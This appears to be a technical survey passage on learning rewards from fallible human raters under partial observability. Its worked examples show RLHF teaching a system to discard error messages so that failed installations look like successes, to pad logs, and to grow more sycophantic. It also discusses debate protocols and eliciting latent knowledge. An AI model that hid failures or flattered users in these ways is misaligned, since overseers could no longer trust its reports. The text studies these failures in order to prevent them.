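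A successful installation adds 10 either way. A visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden one subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the rater minds the concealment. Including the 1 for the drivers, the total return is 11 for success, −4 for a visible failure, −4 − r for a hidden one and 1 for stopping.

If the log confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA, the system either stopped or hid a failure. Let h be the rater's suspicion, the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure. The log then looks worth

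h(−4 − r) + (1 − h) · 1 = 1 − h(5 + r)

Discarding errors changes the log only when the installation fails. It replaces a log worth −4 with one that looks worth 1 − h(5 + r), so it raises the apparent return whenever

h < 5 / (5 + r)

At r = 1, the rater has to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before normal logging looks better. At r = 5, the threshold is 50%. The table gives the average values for r = 1 in two settings. In both, the system learns the action with the highest apparent value.

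| Action after installing the drivers | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and discard errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With a 50% chance of success and 50% suspicion, normal logging is truly best, but the system learns to discard errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5. Even odds seem reasonable for a rater who knows nothing about the system. But if the policy always discards errors, every log that doesn't mention CUDA hides a failure. A rater who knew this would give the policy its true value of 3 and rate it below normal logging.

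A more suspicious rater solves the problem in this setting, but not when the installation is unlikely to succeed. If the chance of success is below one in three, stopping is the best action, but standard RLHF never selects it, whatever the rater suspects. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log. Attempting the installation with errors discarded produces the same log if it fails and a success message if it works, so whenever success is possible, it looks better to the rater than stopping.

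If installing CUDA has a 10% chance of success and the rater's suspicion is 90%, the system learns to attempt the installation with normal logging. Nine in ten attempts fail visibly, and the only benefit of this behaviour, called overjustification, is to show the rater that the system is not hiding anything. If the rater's suspicion were below the 83% threshold, the system would learn to discard errors instead.

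### Verbose logging

In the other main example, the logging is reversed. The system installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful installation doesn't appear in the log. A verbose option also records successes, but it produces a long log that the rater would rather not read.

If we count only the reward after Python is installed, the published formulas imply that a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 5 − r and a failure −1. Stopping is worth 0. A log that confirms Python's installation but doesn't mention NumPy means that the system either stopped or installed NumPy quietly. If the rater assigns probability t to a quiet success, which we call the rater's trust, this log looks worth 5t to the rater.

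Lang and colleagues consider only cases in which normal logging is truly best. Standard RLHF never learns it. When the quiet installation succeeds, the log is the same as after stopping, and when it fails, the log contains an error. Stopping therefore always looks better, unless success is certain. The remaining competitor is verbose logging. The rater sees its results correctly, and with a chance of success p it is worth

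p(5 − r) − (1 − p) = p(6 − r) − 1

The system learns to stop if t > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5. Below that threshold it learns verbose logging. With p = 50% and r = 1, the threshold is 30%.

| Action after installing Python | True value | Apparent value, 90% trust | Apparent value, 10% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with normal logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

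When the rater's trust is 90%, the system does nothing and the rater still gives it most of the credit for installing NumPy. The rater overestimates the reward by 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. When trust is 10%, the system gives up some reward to produce a long log proving that it did the work, which is overjustification.

The case of 90% trust also counts as overjustification under the definition. The rater slightly undervalues normal logging, by 0.25 on average, and does not undervalue stopping, so both the underestimation error and the true return fall. The term therefore covers a policy that gives the rater no extra information, unlike the student who explains too much.

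Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by simulation, holding the chance of success at 50% and varying the rater's belief and the penalty r. In the CUDA example, the learned action switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy example, the learned action matched the formula's prediction in all but four cases, where the system learned verbose logging instead of stopping. A likely reason is that the simulated learner had to represent each return as a sum of rewards for individual states, and in this example no such sum equals the return as it appears to the rater.

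### What remains unknown when the belief is known

Both examples went wrong because the learning method assumed that the rater saw everything. Suppose instead that developers know the rater's belief exactly and use the correct formula, which includes V(o). They can write the belief as a matrix B with one row for each log and one column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the list of returns G gives the values V, which developers can learn up to a constant from unlimited comparisons.

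Some changes to the returns have no effect on V. If two trajectories share a log and the rater considers them equally likely, adding 10 to one return and subtracting 10 from the other leaves their average unchanged, so the rater would make the same choices. The kernel of B is the set of all changes that B maps to zero. When different trajectories share a log and observations are deterministic, there are more trajectories than logs, so the kernel contains nonzero changes.

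Not every change in the kernel is possible, however. The model assumes that a return is a sum of rewards for the states along the way, so the returns of different trajectories constrain one another. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a list of state rewards into a list of returns. Its image, im Γ, is the set of returns that some list of state rewards can produce. Lang and colleagues define the ambiguity as the overlap between the two sets:

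ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

They prove that a return fits the rater's choices if and only if it equals the true return plus an element of the ambiguity plus a constant. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the choices determine the return up to a constant, and therefore the best policy. Otherwise, no amount of data can identify the true return without further assumptions.

In the NumPy example the ambiguity is zero, although two trajectories share a log. The rater can correctly identify three others: doing nothing, failing to install NumPy without Python, and installing Python but then failing to install NumPy. Because returns are sums, these three determine the value of installing Python and stopping:

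(Python, then failure) − (failure alone) + (nothing) = (Python, then stop)

The rater's value for the shared log is an average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by the rater's belief about which one occurred. Because that belief is known, we can then calculate the value of a quiet success.

In the CUDA example, developers cannot recover the rater's values from the rater's choices, even if they model the rater's belief correctly. The log records a successful installation in the same way whether or not the system was discarding errors, so the developers can learn only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. The rater values both at 10. If the rater thinks them equally likely, values of 0 for success with normal logging and 20 for success with errors discarded fit the choices just as well. A system trained on those values would discard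 errors.

Logs that don't mention CUDA are also ambiguous. With 50% suspicion and r = 1, the rater values such a log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. Values of −2 for both would give the same average. The apparent return G_obs passes the test in this example, because it gives every log the same average value as the true return does and some list of state rewards can produce it. So even a method with the correct belief cannot rule out the return that standard RLHF learns by mistake. In the NumPy example, no list of state rewards produces G_obs, so the standard method cannot fit the data perfectly, and this misfit allows a better method to find the true return.

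In the NumPy example, the ambiguity is limited because each return is a sum of the scores of individual states. If a developer instead treats each complete answer as a single state with its own separate score, every list of returns is possible, and any two answers that look identical to the rater leave an ambiguity. To limit that ambiguity, the developer would need assumptions about how the scores of different answers are related.

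Noise in the observations is much less harmful than missing information. Suppose two actions are worth −1 and 2, and the rater considers them equally likely beforehand. The rater then receives a signal that correctly identifies the action taken two times in three, so the rater values the two signals at 0 and 1 on average. A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can solve two equations in two unknowns to recover −1 and 2, even without knowing which signal the rater received on each occasion.

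Modelling the rater's belief correctly can also make things worse. Suppose two actions look alike to the rater and are both worth 0, while a third, recognisable action is worth 1. Standard RLHF chooses the third action, as it should. A method that models the belief correctly may settle on any return that fits the rater's feedback. If the rater considers the first two actions equally likely, values of 5 and −5 fit as well as 0 and 0, because both pairs average 0. The system would then choose the action it values at 5. Lang and colleagues conclude that developers need a way to find a safe return among those that fit, or to act cautiously when several do.

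### A test with synthetic raters

Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a belief-aware version in four settings of the two examples, with r = 1 throughout. The raters were simulated with formulas. The learner received their exact choice probabilities for every pair of trajectories, rather than a sample of choices, and the belief-aware version also received the correct belief matrix. The researchers then computed the best policy for each learned reward. All ten training runs in each setting led to the same policy.

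| Setting | Truly best action | Standard RLHF learned | Belief-aware method learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Normal logging | Discard errors | Discard errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Stop | Normal logging | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Normal logging | Stop | Normal logging |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Normal logging | Verbose logging | Normal logging |

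The standard method failed in all four settings, while the belief-aware method found the best policy in three. The researchers attribute its one failure, in the CUDA setting with 50% suspicion, to the remaining ambiguity. The theory also predicts ambiguity in the other CUDA setting, and they attribute the success there to luck. The theory therefore explains only the two successes in the NumPy example.

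The test confirms that the algebra works when all its conditions hold. It gives little indication of how a belief-aware method would perform with real raters, because the researchers chose settings where the standard method was bound to fail and gave the learner information that no developer has.

### Small errors in the assumed belief

Developers will know a rater's belief only approximately. If the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed belief lead to only small errors in the learned return. Lang and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small ρ,

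size of the error in the return ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · XY(12XY² + 1)

Here ρ is an upper bound on the size of the error in the belief matrix, and ‖G‖ is the size of the true return. Y is the largest factor by which the true belief matrix stretches any possible return, and X is one divided by the square of the smallest such factor. If the matrix shrinks some possible return almost to zero, the case is nearly ambiguous, and X is so large that the guarantee is weak. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's estimated value.

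The bound can be much larger than the actual error. In the example with two noisy signals, suppose the developer assumes the signals are right 70% of the time instead of two-thirds of the time. The inferred values are then −0.75 and 1.75, an error of about 0.35 in Euclidean norm. A simpler bound that Lang and colleagues derive for square matrices allows an error of up to 2.7.

How accurately a developer must estimate a rater's trust depends on how trusting the rater is. In the NumPy example, the developer infers the value of a quiet success by dividing the apparent value of the shared log, 5t, by the assumed trust. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, any assumed figure leads to the right action if the rater's true trust is 90%. If it is 10%, the system learns verbose logging whenever the assumed figure is above 12.5%. An assumed figure of 20%, for example, halves the inferred value of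 a quiet success from 5 to 2.5. A sceptical rater gives the hidden success little weight, so the rater's choices contain little information about its value.

### How far the assumptions reach

The noisy-rational rule is a simplification, but one of Lang and colleagues' examples suggests that changing it would not remove the problem. Suppose action X always produces one log and action Z always produces another. Action Y is the best of the three and usually produces the same log as X, but it occasionally ends in the same state as Z. Standard RLHF must give the log that X and Y share a single score. If that score is higher than Z's, the system picks X, because X always produces the shared log, and if it is lower, the system picks Z. No pattern of choices between the two logs therefore makes the system prefer Y.

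Knowing the rater's belief is harder, because beliefs differ from person to person and developers cannot infer them from the choices alone. In the CUDA example, a rater with 50% suspicion and r = 1 assigns −2 to a log that doesn't mention CUDA, and so does a rater with 30% suspicion and r = 5. The two make the same choices in every comparison, although the second is more trusting and minds concealment more. This is an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that values cannot be separated from errors using behaviour alone. Developers need independent evidence about the belief, for example from asking raters what they think happened.

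The model also assumes that raters have a probability for every possible sequence of states, but nobody has such beliefs about a computer with thousands of files and processes. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling what raters expect about the features that matter to them. Lang and Forré develop this approach, but they still assume that developers can specify a belief model that covers the true one.

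*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes that raters judge behaviour by what they think the system will be capable of after training, as well as by what they believe happened, and reports a human study that supports this. If so, a reward learner that uses a belief matrix covering only past events would misinterpret some choices, even if every entry in the matrix were correct.

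Partial observability is also only one reason a rater may be unable to check an answer. The rater in the two examples cannot find the hidden failure however long they study the log. A rater who has a complete proof but lacks the time or skill to verify it is in a similar position in practice. This is an analogy, though, and the theorems do not establish that it holds.

Finally, the analysis assumes that the environment fixes what the rater observes in each state. The system can choose a command that discards error messages, but it cannot change what a given state looks like to the rater. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out systems that report on their own work, such as one that manages a person's investments and falsely assures them that the investments are growing. This omission is significant for chat assistants and agents that summarise what they have done, because they write much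 of what the rater sees. One could treat each possible report as part of the state, but the belief model would then have to include how far the rater trusts each one.

The same difficulty affects one of the remedies that Lang and colleagues propose, which is to let raters question the system about things they cannot observe. Good answers would bring the rater closer to full observation and could make a model of the rater's belief unnecessary. But developers do not yet know how to find out what the system represents as true and translate it into terms that people understand. Another proposal does not rely on the system's answers. It combines many cheap judgements based on partial observations with fewer expensive ones in which the rater sees everything.

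## Inferring values by modelling the rater's beliefs or bounding their errors

If developers know what a rater mistakenly believed, they can often work out what the rater wanted. Researchers studied this kind of inference before anyone applied it to RLHF. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) objected to methods that treat people as optimal apart from random noise. Their example is someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model may predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

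### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Their method describes a possible person by a utility function, a prior belief about the world, a noise level, and the strength and type of the person's impatience. Each description implies a probability for every action, through the noisy-rational formula applied to what the person expects. Bayes' rule then turns the observed actions into probabilities for the descriptions:

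P(description | actions) ∝ P(actions | description) · P(description)

The test cases show someone walking through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. In one, the walker takes a long route to the Vegetarian Cafe instead of a shorter one past a donut shop. The walker may be avoiding temptation or may just be choosing erratically. If a noodle shop is closed, the walker may also have set out for it without knowing it was closed. The route suggests a strong liking for noodles if the walker was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence about noodles if the walker thought the shop was closed.

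The method can therefore contradict a simple count of choices. In another case, the walker ends up at a donut shop twice and at the Vegetarian Cafe once. The model assigns a 59% probability that the walker prefers the cafe, because the pattern fits someone who gives in to temptation when a donut shop is close. A model that doesn't account for this kind of impatience infers a preference for donuts and has to treat part of the behaviour as noise.

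Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain two of the routes, after telling them that the walker knew the facts. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it, and the model also favours these explanations. This shows that the model's inferences in simple cases are similar to people's. But the walkers were invented and had no real preferences, so the comparison can't show whether either set of inferences is correct. The method also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result only because the researchers restrict it to a short list of possible biases and assign each a probability in advance.

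Modelling beliefs does not always improve predictions. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), a network predicted which of 24 places simulated agents were heading to, when an agent might believe some of them were closed. Removing the network's belief component hardly changed its accuracy, while removing its preference component greatly reduced it. An agent believed at most five places were closed per episode, so beliefs seldom affected the destination. A developer who chose between rater models by their average predictive accuracy could discard the belief model even if it mattered in the few cases where raters are wrong.

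Uncertainty can also make values easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing the facts, and whose values consist of a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor who treats a patient whenever the probability of disease exceeds 20% considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient has either a 1% or a 99% probability of disease, this doctor makes the same decisions as one with a threshold of 80%. An observer can infer the threshold from decisions about patients with intermediate probabilities, if the observer knows what the doctor believed about each patient.

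### Mistaken beliefs about what happens next

When raters compare short clips, they may also consider what they expect to happen after each clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the treasure is five steps to the right. Clip A shows the robot taking one step left, to the edge of the grid, and clip B shows it taking two steps right. If raters counted only the rewards within each clip, they would prefer A because it is shorter.

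A rater who looks ahead sees that the robot has six steps left after A and three after B. The totals are seven and five, so this rater prefers B. Another rater has the same goal but believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, at or next to the treasure. If this rater expects one more step after A, the totals are two and five, and the rater prefers A.

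Marklund and Van Roy represent such choices by the bootstrapped return, which adds a forecast to the rewards in the clip:

score of a clip = sum of the rewards r in the clip + F(final state)

F is the reward the rater expects after the clip, and this expectation may be wrong. The learner fits r and F together, then discards F and trains the system on r alone. If two clips end in the same state, F cancels and the choice depends only on r. Comparisons of clips that end in different states also provide information about F.

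An earlier proposal instead scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available action. Recovering a reward from those scores requires assuming that the rater understands the environment. If the rater approves of moving left because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, the learner infers that something on the left is valuable. With the bootstrapped return, the same approval appears in F as a high forecast for the left edge, and r remains correct.

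The paper supports this with a theorem that rests on two assumptions. First, a reward function can express the rater's preferences between endless courses of events. Second, the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it, and in that future the starting point has no lasting effect on how often each state occurs. Under these assumptions, some pair of r and F reproduces the rater's preferences between clips, and the r in any such pair ranks endless courses of events correctly. The rater's imagined future only shifts r by a constant at every step, which matters only if episodes can end early.

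In a simulation, two raters wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, and one of them believed the robot could pass through walls and emerge on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both sets of choices. With clips that ended in different squares, it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot of data for 25 squares. Learning was slower when forecasts influenced the choices more, and faster when the two clips in each pair ended in the same square.

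The method also works if raters ignore the future, since the learner can set F to zero everywhere. But it assumes that raters correctly see what happens within the clip. A rater who mistakes a hovering hand for a grasp rates the clip as if it showed a grasp, so the learner would give hovering a high reward.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* suggests changing the rater's expectations instead of correcting for them. A rater may approve of the start of an efficient but difficult path, assuming the trained system will complete it. If the system turns out to be less capable, another path might have been better. In the paper's simulations, training usually worked best when raters' beliefs about the system's abilities were close to an ideal the researchers derived. In a human study, priming people with different beliefs about those abilities changed their preferences,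 so developers may be able to improve feedback by telling raters what the system can do.

### Crediting approval to what the rater believed had happened

Lang and Forré address mistakes about the behaviour itself. They describe behaviour by features, the properties that matter to the rater. Each trajectory s has a true strength φ for every feature, and the rater's values give each feature a weight w. The return is the weighted sum:

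G(s) = φ₁(s) · w₁ + φ₂(s) · w₂ + …

The rater judges from an observation o, which may be a video, a log or the whole output. From it the rater forms believed strengths ψ, which may differ from the true ones. The feedback depends on the same weights applied to the believed strengths:

V(o) = ψ₁(o) · w₁ + ψ₂(o) · w₂ + …

The belief matrix of Lang, Foote and colleagues is the special case in which each possible trajectory is its own feature and the believed strengths are probabilities. The general version, which uses features, also covers a rater who sees everything but misjudges it, such as someone who reads a whole proof but misses an error.

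In the robot hand example, the two features are whether the robot grips the object and how many seconds it takes. Suppose the rater values a grip at 4 and each second at −0.5. Hovering in front of the object looks the same on video as gripping it, and in both cases the rater believes there is a 75% chance of a grip.

| Clip | True grip | Believed grip | Seconds | Value to the rater | True return |
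|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovering | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Real grasp | 1 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Obvious miss | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

With β = 1, the rater prefers hovering to the real grasp 82% of the time and the real grasp to the obvious miss 88% of the time. Standard preference learning reproduces the values in the fifth column, up to a constant, so it ranks hovering first.

A developer who knows the believed strengths can interpret the same choices differently. The rater believes that hovering and the real grasp differ only by three seconds. The log-odds between them are 1.5, so each second must be worth −0.5. The real grasp and the obvious miss differ by 0.75 of a grip and two seconds, and the log-odds are 2, so the grip's weight w must satisfy 0.75w − 1 = 2, which gives w = 4. Applying these weights to the true strengths gives the true returns, and the real grasp comes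 first.

Some errors in the assumed beliefs don't change the ranking. If the developer assumes that the rater was certain of a grip in both clips, the inferred value of a grip falls from 4 to 3, but the ranking stays the same. It is more serious to assume that the rater knew the hovering hand was only hovering. An intense dislike of waiting is then the only remaining explanation for why the rater preferred a fast failure to a slow success. The equations give 12 for a grip and −3.5 for each second, so a five-second grasp appears to be worth −5.5. A system trained on those values would do nothing rather than attempt the grasp, although the rater would value it at 1.5.

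### When the choices determine the values

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the rater's feedback leaves no ambiguity about the returns. Any two sets of weights that give the same value to everything the rater sees must then also give the same return to every trajectory. When the weights can take any values, this means every trajectory's true strengths must be a linear combination of the believed strengths. If developers have only comparisons, the same condition applies to the differences between clips.

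The robot example meets this condition. One pair of clips differs only in believed time and another in both time and grip, so the choices determine both weights. The beliefs do not have to be true. The rater was wrong about the hovering hand and unsure about the real grasp, but their choices were still informative because the developer knew how their beliefs varied from clip to clip.

Suppose the rater also cares about scratches on the far side of the object. The camera never shows that side, and the rater always assumes a 10% chance of a scratch. This assumption cancels in every comparison, so the choices don't show whether the rater hates scratches or loves them. The developer could ask the rater to compare two written descriptions that are identical except that one mentions a scratch. If the rater takes the descriptions at face value, the developer can use the answers to infer the weight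 the rater gives to scratches, and apply it to those the rater never notices.

A model can also satisfy the condition but provide too little information in practice. If the rater's belief about a scratch varies only between 10% and 15%, the developer must divide the difference in log-odds by 0.05. An error of 0.1 in that difference then becomes an error of 2 in the value of a scratch, which is half the value of a successful grip.

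### When developers do not know the rater's features

Developers do not have a list of the features in a rater's mind. Lang and Forré therefore replace the rater's true belief model with one that the developers build, and require it to cover the true one. Covering means that, for any values the rater might have, some single set of weights on the developers' features gives both the correct return for every trajectory and the value that the rater gives to every observation.

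If the developers' model is also complete, they can fit its weights to the rater's choices and apply them to the true strengths. Covering guarantees that some set of weights matches both the feedback and the returns. Completeness guarantees that all weights matching the feedback give the same returns, so the fitted weights give the correct returns too. The developers can therefore recover the rater's values without knowing which features the rater had in mind.

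For instance, the rater may think only of a grip, while the developers record contact with each of the robot's two fingers. Suppose that a grip's true strength is the average of the two contacts, and that the rater's belief about the grip is the average of the beliefs the developers ascribe to the rater about the contacts. If the rater gives a full grip a value of 4, a weight of 2 on each contact reproduces that value. If the rater actually judged the grip only by the finger nearer to the camera, these weights would still give the correct return, but they would wrongly predict the rater's choices, and the developers' model might not cover the true one.

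A more detailed model is more likely to cover the rater's true model but less likely to be complete. Suppose the rater always assumes that the far finger touches the object if the near one does. We can then infer from the rater's choices that the two contacts are worth 4 together, but not how to divide that value between them. If only the near finger touches, the return could be any number.

Symmetry can remove this ambiguity, as in Lang and Forré's example of covering. If the developers know that the rater has no reason to prefer either finger, they can require equal weights. Each contact must then be worth 2, and the model is complete again. This requirement is an assumption about values, and the developers cannot test it from the choices here because the rater always believes that both fingers touch or neither does. If the rater cared more about one finger, the restricted model would fit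 the choices perfectly and still give the wrong returns.

For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. A network that processes the full record of the system's behaviour would supply the true strengths. A version adapted to imitate the rater, and given only what the rater saw, would supply the believed strengths. Developers would fit one set of weights to the rater's choices using the second network's representations, then apply those weights to the first network's representations.

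This depends on the two networks representing the same features in the same way, and on the adapted network making the same mistakes as the rater. The other network also has to detect what the rater missed. If it misses a hidden failure too, the strengths it gives as true are wrong. A representation with 5,000 components also has 5,000 weights to determine, and any common way of choosing among weights that fit equally well, such as preferring small ones, adds an assumption that may not match the rater's values.

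The paper presents this proposal as preliminary and reports no experiment. The priming study did not test whether a model built from a network's representations can recover what raters value. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes a more modest adjustment to the Bradley-Terry model to account for annotators' knowledge and judgement.

### Bounding errors without locating them

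Another approach does not require explaining why people err. It starts from debate, a method of supervision in which two AI systems argue for and against a claim in front of a human judge. In theoretical models of debate, fully checking the claim would mean working through a tree of reasoning whose branches end in simple questions for the human. The tree is too large for anyone to work through, so the debaters lead the judge along the part that they dispute.

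Repeating a question removes the human's random errors but not the systematic ones, so a procedure that must handle both also has to use answers to other questions. One modified debate protocol assumes only that the human answers at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and these could be any of the questions.

Alice argues that the claim is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the human's answers to at most a fraction ε of all questions with any answers he likes. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so that Bob may change ten answers. If Alice's argument is a chain of five steps that all need the human's agreement, he can break it by changing one answer. If it depends on the majority answer to 21 separate questions, he may have to change as many as 11, one more than he is allowed.

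The rule protects against false claims because Bob can use his allowance to correct the human's real mistakes. If Alice's argument works only because the human is wrong about eight of the 1,000 questions, Bob marks those eight and supplies the right answers. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that would still work under any set of errors up to the limit. Some true claims also fail, because Bob can replace correct answers with wrong ones. These conclusions hold for ideal debaters with unlimited computing power, but it is less clear what happens when that power is limited.

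Bob also cannot write down his decision for every possible question. One proposed solution is to save a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and use it to decide whether to mark a question, resetting the copy each time. Putting a sample of questions to the copy shows whether it marks too many. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance. Building up its decisions during the debate is also difficult, because the same question for the human may come up in different parts of the argument.

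### Which questions count towards the limit

The fraction ε has no definite meaning until someone specifies how likely each question is. They could use a natural distribution, such as that of the questions people normally receive, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Developers can observe the debaters' questions, but they may not know the natural distribution.

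People's error rate on ordinary questions can be very different from their error rate on the debaters' questions. Suppose people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, and the debaters learn to ask strange questions that all fall within that 1%. The assumption about ordinary questions is still true, but the human is wrong about every question in the debate. If Bob's limit also refers to ordinary questions, he can mark every question in the debate, and Alice can't establish anything from the human's answers. If the limit refers to the debaters' questions, developers need separate evidence that people are usually right about such strange ones.

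The limit may let Bob replace too many answers even without strange questions. Suppose the claim is that a particular program will eventually stop, and the limit counts questions about all programs equally. Only a tiny share of the answers are relevant to this program, so if Bob hears the claim first, he can replace all of them. Alice can then win only if she can prove the claim without the human's help.

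A further objection is that developers cannot measure the error rate, because nobody has correct answers to many of the questions that matter. Teams of experts with more time can produce better answers to some questions, and developers could estimate ε from how often ordinary judges disagree with them, but this estimate would miss any mistakes the experts share with the judges. Developers could also raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This would give about as much protection as is possible while the system remains useful, but the judges' real error rate may be higher than the chosen ε.

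Experiments on judges could make the assumption easier to assess. *Can we trust the judge* proposes using cognitive science techniques in tests of debate with human judges. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines how evaluators' beliefs about the system they judge can bias their evaluations, and notes that oversight research has rarely studied this. A judge who distrusts one debater could be wrong about many questions in the same debate, and an average error rate over all debates would hide this.

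### What each approach must know about the rater

| Approach | What developers must know or assume | What they can leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring beliefs and preferences together | Which biases and false beliefs are possible, and how likely each one is beforehand | Which of them a particular person has |
| Fitting a reward and a forecast | That the rater sees the clip correctly | What the rater expects to happen afterwards |
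| Modelling believed features | What the rater believed in each case, in terms that cover the rater's own features | How much the rater values each feature |
| Limiting errors in a debate | The largest share of wrong answers, and the questions to which that share applies | Which answers are wrong, and why |

The belief model requires the most knowledge, but it can use feedback that is wrong nearly every time. If raters always mistake hovering for grasping, developers can interpret their approval because the mistake is consistent. In a debate, an error this common would require an ε so large that Alice could prove very little. The debate protocol is better suited to rare errors that nobody has identified. Developers could combine the two by modelling the errors they understand and reserving ε for the rest.

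Another difference is that the belief model produces a reward that developers can use to train a system, while the debate only settles whether a claim is true. A rater can learn from the debate whether the robot gripped the object, but still has to decide how much a grip is worth.

Developers need to know the truth to measure a judge's error rate, but they can check part of a belief model by asking raters what they think happened.

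### Asking the system what it knows

Lang, Foote and colleagues propose that raters could question the system and rely on its answers, in which case developers might not need a model of the rater's beliefs. The problem of getting a system to report honestly what it represents as true is called eliciting latent knowledge.

Honest reports are hard to train because developers would train them on answers that people believe to be correct. A system can do well either by reporting what it represents as true or by predicting what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. The two strategies give the same answers wherever people are right, but predicting people's beliefs scores higher where the labellers are wrong. That strategy would be wrong for honest reports, although Lang and Forré's proposal needs a network that predicts raters' beliefs.

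*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) makes some progress on a narrower task. It trains an observer that shares its weights with an assistant and answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. The observer estimates the probability that a behaviour occurred, and its score is how often it ranks a case with the behaviour above a case without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.877 for an assistant trained to answer in the first person. It improved most on existing methods at detecting sycophancy and what the paper calls value leakage. Computing these scores requires cases where researchers already know whether the behaviour occurred, so they do not measure the observer's accuracy where nobody can check.

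## How optimising a learned reward enlarges a bias in the labels

In the earlier example with two possible answers, a biased reward made the system pick the wrong one every time. A real system starts out giving a mixture of good and bad answers, and training changes the proportions. The effect of a biased reward depends on that starting mixture and on how hard developers optimise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. In one of the paper's prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. An answer can endorse this false belief or correct it.

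### The covariance formula

If training finds the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, with its penalty weight η, the new policy takes the probability that the starting policy gave to each answer and multiplies it by a weight w = exp(r/η), where r is the answer's reward. It then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

new probability = starting probability · w / E[w]

E is the average over the starting policy's answers. When η is small, optimisation is strong, because small differences in reward produce large differences in weight.

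Let a be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The rate of agreement is E[a] before training and E[a·w] / E[w] afterwards. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in agreement = (E[a·w] − E[a]·E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(a, w) / E[w]

Because E[w] is always positive, training raises agreement exactly when agreement and the exponential of the reward have a positive covariance under the starting policy. The same formula holds for any other bounded measure of behaviour.

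When every answer either agrees or corrects, the result is easier to read as odds:

new odds of agreement = old odds · (average w of agreeing answers) / (average w of correcting answers)

Suppose a system corrects the user 60% of the time and receives a reward of 1 for each correction. Most of its answers that agree with the user are perfunctory and receive 0, but one in ten is warm and persuasive and receives 3.

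| Answer | Reward | Starting policy | After training, η = 2 | After training, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1 | 60% | 64.7% | 21.2% |
| Perfunctory agreement | 0 | 36% | 23.6% | 1.7% |
| Warm agreement | 3 | 4% | 11.7% | 77.1% |
| All agreement | | 40% | 35.3% | 78.8% |

With the same reward, weak optimisation reduces sycophancy in this example, while strong optimisation nearly doubles it. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite effect, where a few excellent corrections eventually outweigh a general bias towards agreement. The exponential gives the highest-scoring answers more weight as η falls.

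For weak optimisation there is a simpler test. When η is large, w is close to 1 + r/η, and the formula becomes

change in agreement ≈ p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers) / η

where p is the starting rate of agreement. In the table the two means are 0.3 and 1, so the test correctly predicts that light training lowers agreement. It predicts a fall of 8 points at η = 2, where the true fall is 5. At η = 0.5 it gets the direction wrong. A developer who compared average scores, or who tried out the reward with a short training run, could conclude that it discourages sycophancy.

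The factor p(1 − p) is small when a system almost always corrects the user, so training increases agreement only slightly. If the starting policy agreed only 1% of the time, again with one in ten of those answers warm, training at η = 0.5 would raise agreement to about 5%.

### The same effect in best-of-N

The result for best-of-N has the same form. Let U be an answer's reward quantile, the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher. An answer comes first among N when the other N − 1 all score lower, so if no two answers tie, best-of-N multiplies its probability by N·U^(N−1), and

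change in agreement = N · Cov(a, U^(N−1))

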